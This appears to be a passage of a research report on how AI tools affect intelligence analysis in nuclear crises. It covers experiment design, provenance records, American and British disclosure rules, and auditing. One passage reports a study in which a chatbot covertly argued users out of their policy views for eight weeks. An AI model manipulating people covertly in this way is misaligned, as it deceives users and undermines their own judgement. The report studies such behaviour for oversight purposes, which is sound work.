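The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With *p*₁ = 0.4 and *p*₂ = 0.6, the result is 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 people per group and 190 in all. With 15 people per group, about the size of the German experiment, the agency would have about a one in five chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting a smaller rise, from 40 to 50 per cent, would require about 385 people per group.

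Few agencies can spare 190 nuclear analysts, but they can test each analyst on more than one error. Ten answers from one person carry less information than answers from ten people, because an analyst careful enough to catch one error is more likely to catch the others. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, ten answers carry about as much information as 3.6 independent ones, so 27 analysts per group, each tested on ten errors, would be enough. Studies of teams need more people for the same reason. If analysts work in teams of five and teammates' results have a correlation of 0.2, the agency needs about 34 teams, or 170 people, in each group.

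### Registering the plan

Researchers should also write down how they will analyse the results before they collect any. The plan should state the main question, the measure they will use to answer it, the number of participants and the grounds for excluding anyone. They then file a dated copy where they can't change it, a step called preregistration. An agency that must keep its plan secret could file it with its inspector general.

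Without a plan, researchers can easily find an effect by accident. If they make ten independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level and AI has no effect on any of them, the chance that at least one will look significant is still about 40 per cent. An agency that has just bought an expensive tool may be tempted to report only the significant results.

Honest researchers can also mislead themselves when they look for patterns after seeing the results. In the German experiment, Nitzl and colleagues sorted the tasks into categories by how clearly the AI group had done better, then looked for what the tasks in each category had in common. This is a sensible way to form a hypothesis, but the same results cannot also confirm it. To test whether AI helps less with ambiguous questions, researchers would need to classify new questions as factual or ambiguous beforehand and run the experiment again.

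### The same report with and without an AI label

Researchers can test whether people treat a report differently when they know that AI helped write it. They give everyone the same text but label it as AI-assisted for only half the readers, chosen at random. Because the text is the same, any difference between the two groups' responses comes from the label. The test does not measure whether AI makes reports better or worse, and it fails if readers overlook the label or assume that every report involves AI.

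Experiments with the public suggest that AI labels do little to change how persuasive a message is. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, reports on a survey in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages were about equally persuasive whether the label credited an AI or a human expert, although most participants believed the labels. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a British experiment in which an AI label also had only a small effect, but a warning that the chatbot was trying to persuade people reduced its influence on all 60 policy issues tested.

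The cadets in the aircraft experiment also switched answers about as often after recommendations from an AI adviser (6.5 per cent) as from a human one (6.1 per cent). The adviser's reported testing had a larger effect. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good judgement, and in real life it usually would be. In the experiment, though, the researchers set right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate. Telling analysts that a tool has passed its tests may therefore make them more willing to accept its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

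A test of a label should include both a sound report and a flawed one. A useful label would make readers more doubtful of the flawed report without making them dismiss the sound one. If it lowers their trust in both equally, they have become more suspicious but no better at telling good analysis from bad.

### Survey vignettes

A vignette is a short invented situation that ends with a question about what the reader would think or do. Researchers randomly vary one or more details, such as whether a warning comes from an AI, and compare the answers to isolate the effect of each detail. Answering takes only a few minutes, so busy and senior people may agree to take part. In *Out of the Loop Again*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) gave British members of Parliament and the public a vignette about a Russian invasion of Estonia, and found that nuclear threats seemed more credible when an automated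 system would carry them out. The experiment is unusual in putting a nuclear question to politicians, but it was about automating launches, not intelligence.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new military AI technology in an invented war and rated how far they trusted it. Features such as the technology's purpose, its precision and the number of civilian deaths varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust was 70 for the most precise systems and 59 for the least precise. It was 68 for systems that shared control with people and 59 for fully autonomous ones. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it. The main weakness of such vignettes is that people may act differently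 from how they say they would.

These preferences are sensible and contradict the idea that officers trust any machine blindly. But an officer's rating of an imaginary system does not show whether that officer would notice a missing caveat in the middle of the night. The survey also described technology used by army forces in a large war, so its results are only indirect evidence about advice to a president. Lushenko argues that senior officers apply similar standards at every level of war, but acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

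Researchers can make a test more realistic by letting people use a working tool. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is built around a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting.

### Wargames and tabletop exercises

In a wargame, people play advisers or leaders as a crisis unfolds. Researchers can run the same crisis many times, giving AI-enriched reports to some groups and conventional reports to others. Unlike a survey, a game shows how people argue, defer to one another and pass on information. For example, an official who privately doubts an AI assessment may say nothing once two colleagues have accepted it. The simulations in which language models played national leaders could not show how people influence one another in this way.

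The main weakness is the small number of games. A game with eight players produces eight sets of opinions but only one decision. Detecting a rise from 40 to 60 per cent in the share of groups that catch an error would take about 95 games with the tool and 95 without it. Later decisions are also hard to compare between games. If one group orders a strike in the first hour and another opens talks, they face different crises from then on. Researchers can limit this problem by giving every group the same reports at fixed times and concentrating on the first decision.

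The best public evidence about senior officials comes from the British CETaS study. Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from across the British government discussed an election-security crisis. The exercise used invented results from a fictional but technically plausible machine-learning system that classified data.

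The decision-makers generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain its cause. For example, they might accept an AI tool's count of missile launchers leaving a base but want people to judge whether the launchers were preparing for an attack or an exercise. This division seems reasonable, though AI tools can also miscount launchers. The decision-makers were also more willing to trust an AI finding if other intelligence, from methods they could understand, supported it.

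The study describes what officials said and how they reasoned, but it does not measure how much AI changed their decisions. Measuring that would have required other officials to discuss the same findings presented as the work of human analysts. The participants' knowledge of AI also varied greatly, so an average for 16 people would mean little. The study is still useful for designing experiments because it suggests what to vary, such as whether the AI finding concerns an event or a cause and whether other intelligence supports it.

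### Slow influence and fading effects

Most experiments last less than an hour, but an analyst may use the same AI tool every day for years. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested longer exposure in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

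Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The study was preregistered and large, so this is good evidence that covert persuasion through everyday chat is weak. But the participants were not officials. They used the chatbot for their own purposes, and the policy came up only when it fit the conversation, whereas an analyst who covers a foreign missile force would ask about that force all day. A slanted summary also differs from an argument because it changes the evidence the analyst sees. An agency could repeat the experiment with analysts, using invented countries and summaries that slightly overstate the threat.

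The size of an effect also depends on when researchers measure it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), opinions had shifted by 12.9 percentage points immediately after conversations with an AI, but only 1.9 points remained when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. A president who must decide within minutes of a briefing would feel the full immediate effect, while the later figure is the better guide for an assessment read a month before a decision. Experiments should therefore measure both.

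### From an experiment to a real crisis

Decision-makers in a real crisis are more stressed, more senior and more used to secrecy than most participants in these experiments. They also don't think a researcher is watching them. Each difference could make AI more or less influential than the experiments suggest.

Researchers can reproduce a little of the stress of a crisis. Horowitz and Kahn gave participants as little as seven seconds to identify an aircraft and hid more of the picture in the harder rounds. In those rounds, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch answers after AI advice. This suggests that people rely more on a machine when a task is harder, but the experiment did not test the effects of exhaustion or fear for one's family.

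Real accidents suggest that stress can lead people either to trust an automated system too much or to wrongly reject it. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to a faulty automated identification system and the crews' habit of relying on it. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with a wrong one. A test should therefore include both wrong AI advice and correct advice that is alarming or unwelcome.

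Seniority is harder to imitate in an experiment. Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public on the grounds that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft. That is reasonable for their task, but not for studying presidents, who have advisers, long experience and political interests. The cadets, who were about 23 on average, are also poor stand-ins for a national security adviser. Presidents rarely see a tool's raw output, so it makes sense to test analysts on summaries and filters, briefers on what they pass on, and senior officials on finished intelligence. Wood and colleagues' argument also implies that a result for a tool that identifies aircraft is weak evidence about a summarising tool.

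Secrecy could change how much people trust a tool. An analyst may assume that software on a classified network has passed strict checks, and the cadets' results suggest that this belief makes people more willing to follow the software's advice. Analysts also know things about their sources that outside researchers can't include in a vignette. An agency could give the same analysts a classified and an unclassified version of a test. If they behaved alike in both, experiments with public material would be stronger evidence about how analysts do classified work. Outside researchers would still have to rely on the agency's account of the classified results.

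Finally, people may behave differently when they know they are being observed, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that it may have affected their tabletop exercise. Officials have good reason to sound careful about AI in front of colleagues and researchers, and analysts have good reason to check every source during a test. If 60 per cent of analysts catch a seeded error in an announced test, the share on an ordinary day is probably lower. An agency can reduce the problem by telling staff that it will test them sometime during the year, getting their consent, and then seeding errors in routine exercises without saying which exercises.

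## Recording and disclosing the use of AI

Tests before a crisis can show how often a tool drops caveats and how often analysts notice, but not what happened to a particular report. To find that out, an investigator needs a provenance record, which sets out the sources, tools, prompts and people behind each statement in the report. The agency has to make this record while the work is going on, because suppliers replace models within months and analysts soon forget which ideas were their own.

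An agency should record every use of AI, since nobody knows in advance which uses will matter, but a president does not need to hear about most of them.

### One report and its record

An investigator can answer most questions from a record of eight items: the model and its version, its settings, the prompt, the documents retrieved, the full output, the analyst's edits, the reviewer's checks, and the sentences in the finished report that depend on the output. Each entry also needs a timestamp.

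Suppose an agency releases this fictional report on the hillside tunnel at 15:30 on 9 June:

1. Trucks have hauled rock from the tunnel every night since 2 June.
2. The tunnel is likely to house centrifuges.
3. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, which rests on three sources.

The analyst wrote the first sentence from satellite images, without AI, and based the other two on a language model's summary of the week's reporting. The table lists the entries in the record of that summary and the effect of losing each one.

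| Item | Entry in this case | If the entry is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model A, version 3.2 | The investigator can still see the mistakes in the output, but can't rerun the same model or find other reports it affected |
| Settings | 150-word limit, the agency's usual instructions | A rerun may differ from the original only because the settings differ |
| Prompt | "What evidence is there that the site is an enrichment plant?" | The investigator can't tell whether the question invited a one-sided answer |
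| Documents retrieved | 12 of the week's 40 reports, by number | The investigator can't tell whether the model lost a caveat or never received it |
| Full output | 150 words, including "Three sources indicate that the tunnel houses centrifuges" | The investigator can see that the report overstates its sources, but not whether the model or the analyst was at fault |
| Edits | At 14:20 the analyst changed "houses" to "is likely to house" and added the confidence rating | The investigator can compare the output with the report, but not tell who made each change, or when |
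| Reviewer | A supervisor checked the format at 15:10 and opened none of the sources | The investigator can't tell whether anyone checked the analyst's work |
| Dependent sentences | 2 and 3 | Shared phrases reveal some links, but not ideas that the analyst put into new words |

With the full record, the investigator can open the 12 retrieved reports. One comes from a source with second-hand access who said the tunnel "may" house centrifuges, and two others repeat that source's claim. The model made two mistakes: it dropped the "may" and counted one source as three. The analyst softened the claim without going back to the sources, and passed on the wrong count. One of the 28 reports that the search left out calls the site a water project. The search probably left it out because the analyst had asked only for evidence of enrichment.

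AI was clearly present and contributed to sentences 2 and 3. The record can't show whether AI was decisive, because that depends on what the president already believed and would have done without the report.

The full output is probably the worst entry to lose, though a rerun can recover some of the missing information. Suppose the stored model drops the "may" in 80 of 100 reruns, and analysts drop a caveat from an accurate summary about one time in ten. If analysts never restore a caveat the model dropped, the probability that the model was at fault is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 98 per cent. If the model drops the word in only 10 of the reruns, the probability is about 53 per cent, which tells the investigator almost nothing about who was at fault. A rerun also requires the model version, the settings, the prompt and the documents, so an agency that loses several entries at once loses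 much more than one would expect from the table.

The list of dependent sentences is the least reliable entry because it depends on the analyst's own account. An analyst may believe that a sentence came from the satellite images when the summary had suggested it. McMahon expects it to become harder to separate a tool's suggestions from an analyst's own thinking. Software can help by logging when the analyst opened the output and when each sentence first appeared. It would help more if the analyst wrote down an estimate before opening the output.

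The record of the summary also includes when each reader received the report, which an investigator needs to show that it arrived before the decision. It also links to the records of any AI used earlier, such as a machine translation of an intercept or a filter's scores and threshold. Without these links, the record would look complete even if a filter had already removed the most important intercept.

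### What the American rules require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets common rules in Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). ICD 203 contains the analytic standards, including the probability ranges for words such as "likely". ODNI first issued it in 2007, after the failed assessments of Iraq's weapons. McMahon points out that it does not explicitly mention technology. It requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their "sources, data, and methodologies", and "methodologies" could reasonably include a language model. But analysts can only describe the tools they know about, and they may not know that software filtered or translated the material before it reached them.

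In 2024, McMahon proposed an addition to ICD 203 that would require analysts using generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. McMahon deliberately left out the bulk processing of data, so the addition would cover the summary in the example but not a filter. It would not require analysts to save the prompt or the output.

ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires nearly every finished report to contain sourcing information, through citations, descriptions of individual sources and statements that summarize the sources as a whole. It also tells analysts to avoid "exhaustive source listings". These rules make it possible to check a claim against its source, but they don't cover the tools analysts use. The fictional report could cite all three reports on centrifuges and appear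 properly sourced, even though the analyst had read none of them.

A more detailed standard, ICS 206-01, does cover AI. According to Federal News Network, ODNI issued it on 2 December 2024 to replace a 2017 version that was not public. It sets out how to cite public information, commercial data and the intelligence that agencies derive from them. Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT* explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so the citation must give readers enough detail to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a blogger's guide to the standard, lists these details: the tool's name, its performance figures, the origin of its training data, the model version and the relevant settings.

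Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* quotes the standard's sample description for generative AI, which names an invented platform and gives the full prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. An analyst who followed this example would preserve the prompt, which the older directives do not require. If a commercial supplier has repackaged someone else's data, the citation should also give the original owner, where the data are held and any changes made to them. These details could reveal that apparently separate suppliers are selling the same unverified claim.

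ICS 206-01, which contains the most detailed American rules on citing AI, applies to all-source assessments as well as to reports built only on open material. But it governs the use of public and commercial information, so it does not clearly cover a model that summarises secret intercepts. Much of the evidence in a nuclear crisis would be secret, so the rules may not apply to AI used to analyse it.

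The standard also requires analysts to preserve a copy of any rapidly changing source that helped to shape a report's conclusions for at least one year after the report's release. Zubic adds that the period is longer for long-term products such as National Intelligence Estimates. A chatbot's answer arguably counts as a rapidly changing source, since the same question can produce a different answer a minute later. But one year is short for an investigation. Britain's Chilcot inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq did not report until 2016. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* notes that agencies often keep their own reports permanently, so a report could easily outlast the AI output behind it.

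The broadest rules are in ICD 505, signed on 17 January 2025 and set out in ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Agencies must be able to audit their AI systems, must audit them periodically, and must enter every model in a central registry. They must keep inputs and outputs traceable "to the maximum extent practicable". Staff remain responsible for any analysis that draws on AI. The directive also makes ODNI's ethics guidance a minimum safeguard. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) has sections on tracking model versions and documenting a model's settings and limitations.

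ICD 505 also requires agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when they receive data "produced or substantially influenced by" the agencies' AI. It does not define "substantially". The requirement clearly covers a machine-written summary sent straight to a reader, and probably covers the fictional report, since the report's main judgement came from such a summary. It is unclear whether the requirement covers a report whose analyst saw only what a filter had passed.

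An agency may withhold the notice for operational reasons, for security, or to protect its sources and methods. These grounds are sensible, but they could apply to much nuclear intelligence. The clause does not require the agency to record that it withheld a notice, or why, so an investigator who finds no notice can't conclude that nobody used AI.

The directive also exempts free public AI tools from almost all its rules if the agency has not modified them and its staff use them lawfully on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst could ask a free chatbot what cooling equipment a centrifuge hall needs, and ICD 505 would not require a notice to the reader. ICS 206-01 would probably still require a citation if the answer went into the report, but the answer might leave no trace if it only changed what the analyst looked for next.

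These rules may change. ODNI amended ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, after President Trump's orders of 20 January 2025 ended federal diversity programmes, but left the passages on records and disclosure unchanged. In April 2026, ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included all three directives and ICS 206-01, under a notice that the community's policies were "currently under review for compliance with Executive direction". The notice gives no timetable and mentions no particular directive. The intelligence community's open-source executive, Jason Barrett, had earlier called ICS 206-01 "the first of several updates", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*. An investigator should establish which version was in force on the day the agency released the report.

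### British standards

Britain's rules are shorter and more general. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) publishes the Common Analytical Standards for British assessment bodies. One standard requires analysis to be auditable, which PHIA (2025) defines as "fully-referencing products to ensure judgements are supported by a solid evidence base". *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, a government guide to the skills analysts need, also says they should record their sources clearly enough for an effective audit.

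The definition of "auditable" does not mention AI. An agency could read it narrowly, as requiring analysts to cite the documents behind a judgement, or broadly, as requiring them to show how they got from those documents to the judgement. Only the broad reading would require analysts to save their prompts and the AI's outputs. It seems closer to the standard's purpose, because citing a document does little to support a judgement if the analyst has read only an AI summary of it. Hughes and colleagues warn that opaque models make this standard harder to meet. PHIA allows each organisation to expand on the standards, so a British agency could adopt the broad reading without waiting for a national rule.

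### "Machine-generated GEOINT"

The clearest public example of disclosure is a label used by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps for the US government. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, described the label in remarks reported in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. A template around each fully automated product carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know that no person had touched the product, so that they could weigh the risk and ask questions.

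The label is more informative than a simple warning because it includes a grid showing whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product, or both. The difference matters because a machine that only distributes an analyst's work can't mistake a pump for a centrifuge. Software fills in the grid from information about each product, so analysts spend no time on it.

But most analysis that reaches a president will mix human and machine work. Suppose software detects missile launchers leaving a base, and an analyst glances at the image for five seconds and approves the result. The product can't strictly be labeled as untouched by human hands, but its accuracy still depends almost entirely on the software. A reader who has learned to look for the label might take its absence as a sign of careful human work. NGA has not published the template or its full wording, so outsiders can't tell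 how it treats such cases.

A proposal for the US Air Force, *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing*, would cover some of them. It recommends a prominent notice on any document written with generative AI, a statement that someone has verified the generated information, and a citation for each generated passage. It suits mixed documents better than NGA's label because readers can see which passages came from a machine. However, it would not cover a judgement that an analyst wrote in their own words after reading a machine's summary, or anything that a filter removed.

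An agency could instead extend NGA's grid to cover filtering, translating, summarising, assessing and drafting, and record whether a person checked the result of each. For the fictional report, the most useful entry would be "A language model summarised the reporting on centrifuges. The analyst did not read the original reports." A president who saw that entry could ask someone to read the originals, but would have no obvious question to ask after seeing only "AI was used in this report".

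### When to tell the official

Hughes and colleagues argue against labelling every use of AI, because some uses are so minor that mentioning them would only distract a busy reader. A detailed account of a tool could also lead an official to give its findings more weight than other evidence. The officials they interviewed generally thought that most finished reports needed no more than a statement that AI was used, because the analyst is responsible for accounting for the tool's limitations.

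That argument works only if the analyst knows the limitations and takes them into account. In the fictional report, the analyst passed on the model's count of sources without checking it, so the confidence rating concealed the problem.

CETaS, the research centre behind the study, wants PHIA to set a threshold for telling officials about AI, but does not propose a precise one. The study distinguishes a tool that only helps to corroborate a source from one whose error could make the whole assessment invalid. This suggests a simple test in which the analyst tells the official about the AI if an error in its output would change the likelihood or the confidence rating. The centrifuge report would meet that threshold, but a machine translation that a linguist had checked against the original usually would not.

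A threshold of this kind needs an exception for filters, because an analyst can't judge how a missing item would have changed the report without knowing what the item was. When a judgement rests on an absence of evidence, such as "we have seen no preparations for an attack", the agency could instead disclose how often the filter missed items in tests.

Above the threshold, CETaS recommends a layered approach, in which the report stays readable for people with no technical knowledge and details of the system's performance and limitations are available on request, perhaps in an annex. The recommendation draws on the tabletop exercise with 16 senior British officials, some of whom wanted far more technical detail than others. Those with expertise led the discussion, which left the others out of parts of it. One participant admitted to knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide.

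A conversation might have helped that official more than an annex. CETaS therefore also recommends short, optional briefings by experts just before meetings at which a major decision rests on AI-enriched intelligence. The experts would come from the government's network of scientific advisers, and the briefings could end once officials were used to such intelligence. Because the briefings would be optional, the officials who most need them may skip them.

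The usefulness of these measures depends on how much time there is. A government that spends several months considering a strike on a suspected enrichment plant has ample time for an annex and a briefing. During a change in alert level, officials may have time for only two sentences about the tool. A president deciding whether to launch on warning has no time for any of these, so any explanation of how AI affects the warning has to come long before, in training and exercises.

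Labels can also fail because of how people read them. If 95 per cent of reports carry the same notice, it doesn't help readers tell reports apart, and they will probably stop noticing it. Experiments with the public suggest that simple AI labels do little to change how persuasive a message is. But officials in the CETaS exercise examined AI-enriched intelligence much more closely than they usually would other kinds, and some wanted corroboration that a real crisis might not allow. Hughes and colleagues also warn that an official may reject a sound result because of recent news that a different AI system failed. Dismissing an accurate warning for that reason could put a president in as much danger as believing a false alarm.

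The two findings are compatible because the public read short political messages, while the officials discussed a system at length. Together they suggest that a label's wording and setting matter more than its presence. A notice that identifies the weak step gives the reader a reason to doubt one sentence rather than the whole report.

### Time and security

Writing records by hand can take analysts a great deal of time. If an analyst asks a language model 30 questions a day and takes two minutes to copy out the details of each, that adds up to an hour a day, or about 27 working days over a year of 220 days. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that AI could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year, so the record-keeping could use up over half the time saved.

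Software can record nearly all of the entries automatically, so the analyst only has to mark which sentences depend on AI. If that takes five minutes a day, it adds up to a little over two working days a year. Agencies already have a machine-readable format for citations, described in ODNI's *XML Data Encoding Specifications for Source Citations*, and developers could extend it to include a link to each provenance record. Checking the AI's work is a separate task and probably takes longer. CETaS warns that checking outputs by hand could cancel out the time that AI saves, but analysts who skip the checks leave part of the job undone.

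The logs are also a security risk, because a year of prompts would show a foreign spy what an agency wants to know, what it already has and which questions it can't answer. Under ICD 505, if a model could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of any of those data. The log may then be classified higher than the report, so a reviewer cleared to read the report may be unable to open the log.

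An agency can reduce both problems by splitting the record. The model version, the times and the names of the checks can accompany the report, while the prompts, documents and outputs stay in a restricted store. The report can also include a hash of the restricted part, a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if the file is altered. An auditor with the right clearance can later recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the record, but this doesn't show that the record was complete or truthful when it was made.

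Analysts may change their behaviour if they think managers will search the logs for mistakes. Some might stop asking a tool to argue against their own view, for fear that the exchange will later look like evidence that they hid doubts. Others might use a free chatbot that the agency does not log. An agency can discourage this by restricting who may read the logs and for what purpose, and by making the logged tool at least as convenient as the alternatives.

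## Auditing AI use and settling who answers for it

An investigator can use a provenance record to find out what happened to one report. To learn how often AI causes serious errors, auditors have to check many reports against their provenance records, including reports that nobody has complained about. The auditors also need enough independence to report unwelcome findings.

### From a list of reports to a finding

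Auditors begin by defining the set of reports they want to draw conclusions about, such as everything an agency released in one year. The set should include reports with no record of AI use, because an analyst may have used a chatbot without saying so, and reports the agency later withdrew, because those are the most likely to contain errors. It should also include reports from military commands, since the analyst behind the false report about a Chinese ship worked at Special Operations Command, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's reporting.

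Next, the auditors draw a random sample from the release list. They shouldn't let the producing unit choose, because it would probably offer its best work. Suppose the agency released 10,000 reports: 100 on nuclear matters, 900 on other military matters and 9,000 on routine subjects. A simple random sample of 300 would contain about three nuclear reports. It would be better to check all 100 nuclear reports, along with random samples of 100 other military reports and 100 routine ones.

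For each report, an auditor traces each sentence of the main judgements back to the AI output behind it, and then to the original documents. In the fictional report on the hillside tunnel, this would show that the "three sources" were a single source with second-hand access. The auditor also has to search the items that any filter rejected. A random sample of 300 from 9,800 rejected items would have only about a 3 per cent chance of including a particular missing intercept. Searching for items that contradict the report's judgement is more likely to find it.

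The auditors then rate each error by its possible consequences. An error is minor if correcting it would not change the judgement, and serious if correcting it would change the likelihood or the confidence rating. A serious error on a nuclear matter belongs in a higher class because an official might act on it within hours. The rating should depend on what a reader could reasonably have done with the report, even if nobody acted on it. Two auditors should rate each error independently, without knowing whether a person or a machine made it.

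Because nuclear reports are over-represented in the sample, the auditors must weight the results before estimating an overall error rate. Suppose they find two serious errors in the nuclear reports, three in the military sample and one in the routine sample. Each sampled military report stands for nine and each routine one for 90, so the estimate is 2 + 27 + 90, or 119 errors in 10,000 reports. That is about 1.2 per cent, against 2 per cent in the unweighted sample. However, a single routine report accounts for 90 of the 119 estimated errors, and one error in a sample of 100 is compatible with anything from a handful to almost 500 errors in the 9,000 routine reports.

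Finally, the auditors report to someone outside the unit that wrote the reports, whose managers have obvious reasons to call a serious error minor.

### What 300 clean reports can show

If 1 per cent of reports contain a serious AI error, auditors need to check about 300 randomly chosen reports for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The probability that *n* reports are all free of serious errors is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 0.05 when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 300. At two working days per report, checking them would occupy three auditors for most of a year. If the auditors recognise only 70 per cent of the serious errors they come across, they need about 430 reports.

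The same arithmetic limits what a clean audit can prove. If the auditors check 300 reports and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, because a rate that high would produce a clean result one time in twenty. Under the statistical rule of three, the upper limit on the error rate after *n* clean checks is about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence.

Nuclear-related reports are too rare for sampling to work well. If an agency produces 100 a year and one has a serious error, auditors would have to check 95 to have a 95 per cent chance of including it, so they might as well check them all. A full check would show how many errors the auditors could find in that year's reports, but the agency also needs to know how likely errors are in next year's, including any that analysts write in a crisis. For that purpose the 100 reports are still only a sample, and finding no errors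 in them is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 per cent. At that rate, a president who read 20 such reports during a crisis would have about a 46 per cent chance of reading at least one with a serious error.

The agency could wait three years to collect 300 nuclear reports, but by then it would probably have changed the model several times. Adding 200 routine reports would not help much either, since a model that summarises trade statistics well may still do badly with contradictory intercepts. Errors also cluster, because a model that misreads one kind of building may do so in every report on that subject. This means 300 reports on ten subjects provide less information than the formula implies.

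Auditors can learn more from small errors, such as lost caveats, because they are more common than serious ones. If 1 per cent of nuclear reports contain a serious error, and there are about 30 lost caveats for every serious error, then 100 reports will contain about one serious error and 30 lost caveats. Thirty is enough for auditors to notice if a new version of the model doubles the number of lost caveats. The method assumes that small and serious errors have the same causes, which auditors should check whenever they find a serious one.

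Showing that AI made reports worse takes far more data than counting errors, because auditors need a comparison with reports written without it. To distinguish an error rate of 2 per cent with AI from 1 per cent without it, at the usual 80 per cent power, they would need about 2,300 reports of each kind. No agency produces that many comparable nuclear reports, so experiments with deliberately planted errors are a better way to test whether AI makes reports worse.

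### Estimating how much text a machine wrote

Auditors may suspect that analysts use AI more than they admit. They can test this with statistics, because language models use some words more often than people do. Suppose a certain word appears in 2 per cent of the sentences that analysts write and 10 per cent of the sentences that a model writes. If it appears in 3.6 per cent of the agency's sentences this year, the share *α* that a model wrote satisfies

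0.036 = (1 − *α*) × 0.02 + *α* × 0.10

so *α* is 0.2, or 20 per cent. With 100,000 sentences, random variation would move this estimate by only about 1.5 percentage points either way. In practice, researchers use hundreds of words at once and look for the value of *α* that best fits all of them. An agency has a good sample of human writing in its reports from before 2022, though analysts' own style may have changed since then, partly because they read so much machine-written text.

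The same evidence is too weak to justify accusing anyone over a single report. Suppose the word appears in two of a report's 30 sentences. That pattern is about 2.3 times as likely if the model wrote the whole report as if an analyst did. An auditor who was 20 per cent sure that the model wrote it should become only about 37 per cent sure.

A detector that combines many clues would do better but would still lead to false accusations. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of machine-written reports and 1 per cent of human ones, and a model wrote 200 of the agency's 10,000 reports. It would correctly flag 180 reports and wrongly flag 98, so people would have written more than a third of the flagged reports. Analysts who follow a strict house style might be falsely accused more often than others. The detector would also miss ideas that analysts took from a chatbot and reworded.

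These methods can help auditors check the records as a whole. If a fifth of an agency's sentences look machine-written but the logs account for only a twentieth, auditors know that many analysts are using AI without recording it. They can then interview staff or check network traffic. They still won't know whether the text is accurate, since both models and analysts can make mistakes.

### Who should do the checking

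An agency's own analytic-standards office is the cheapest auditor. Its staff have the necessary clearances and already grade finished reports against the analytic standards, but they answer to the same leaders who bought the AI tools. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee reported in May 2026, would require agency heads to develop metrics for how well reports meet the standards and to use those metrics when informing Congress. Most all-source reports would also need a section explaining their sources, uncertainty and alternatives. Reports of fewer than 300 words and anything produced for the President's Daily Brief would not need that section, though they would still have to meet the standards. An auditor checking material in the President's Daily Brief would therefore have to rely on the provenance record.

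Inspectors general work inside a department but report to both its head and Congress. They can demand documents and take sworn statements, so they suit an audit that an agency would rather avoid. However, American law allows the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to stop an inspector general's inquiry on national-security grounds, provided they tell Congress why. In September 2026, three senators asked both officials to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the ship report and the strike on the school in Minab, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). A House bill would give the intelligence community's inspector general more law-enforcement powers, but ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* says they are for investigating fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement,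 which may not include poor analysis.

Legislative committees can question people whom an agency's auditors cannot reach, including those around the president. In October 2026, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked the White House for a briefing on how it preserves staff members' questions to AI systems and the systems' answers. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, their letter cited press reports that President Trump had spent hours with the chatbot Grok in December 2025 and had asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Raskin and Garcia argue that such exchanges are presidential records under a 1978 law. If a president consults a chatbot directly, there is no finished report to audit, and the saved conversation may be the only evidence. But both men lead the minority party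 on their committees, so they cannot compel a briefing on their own.

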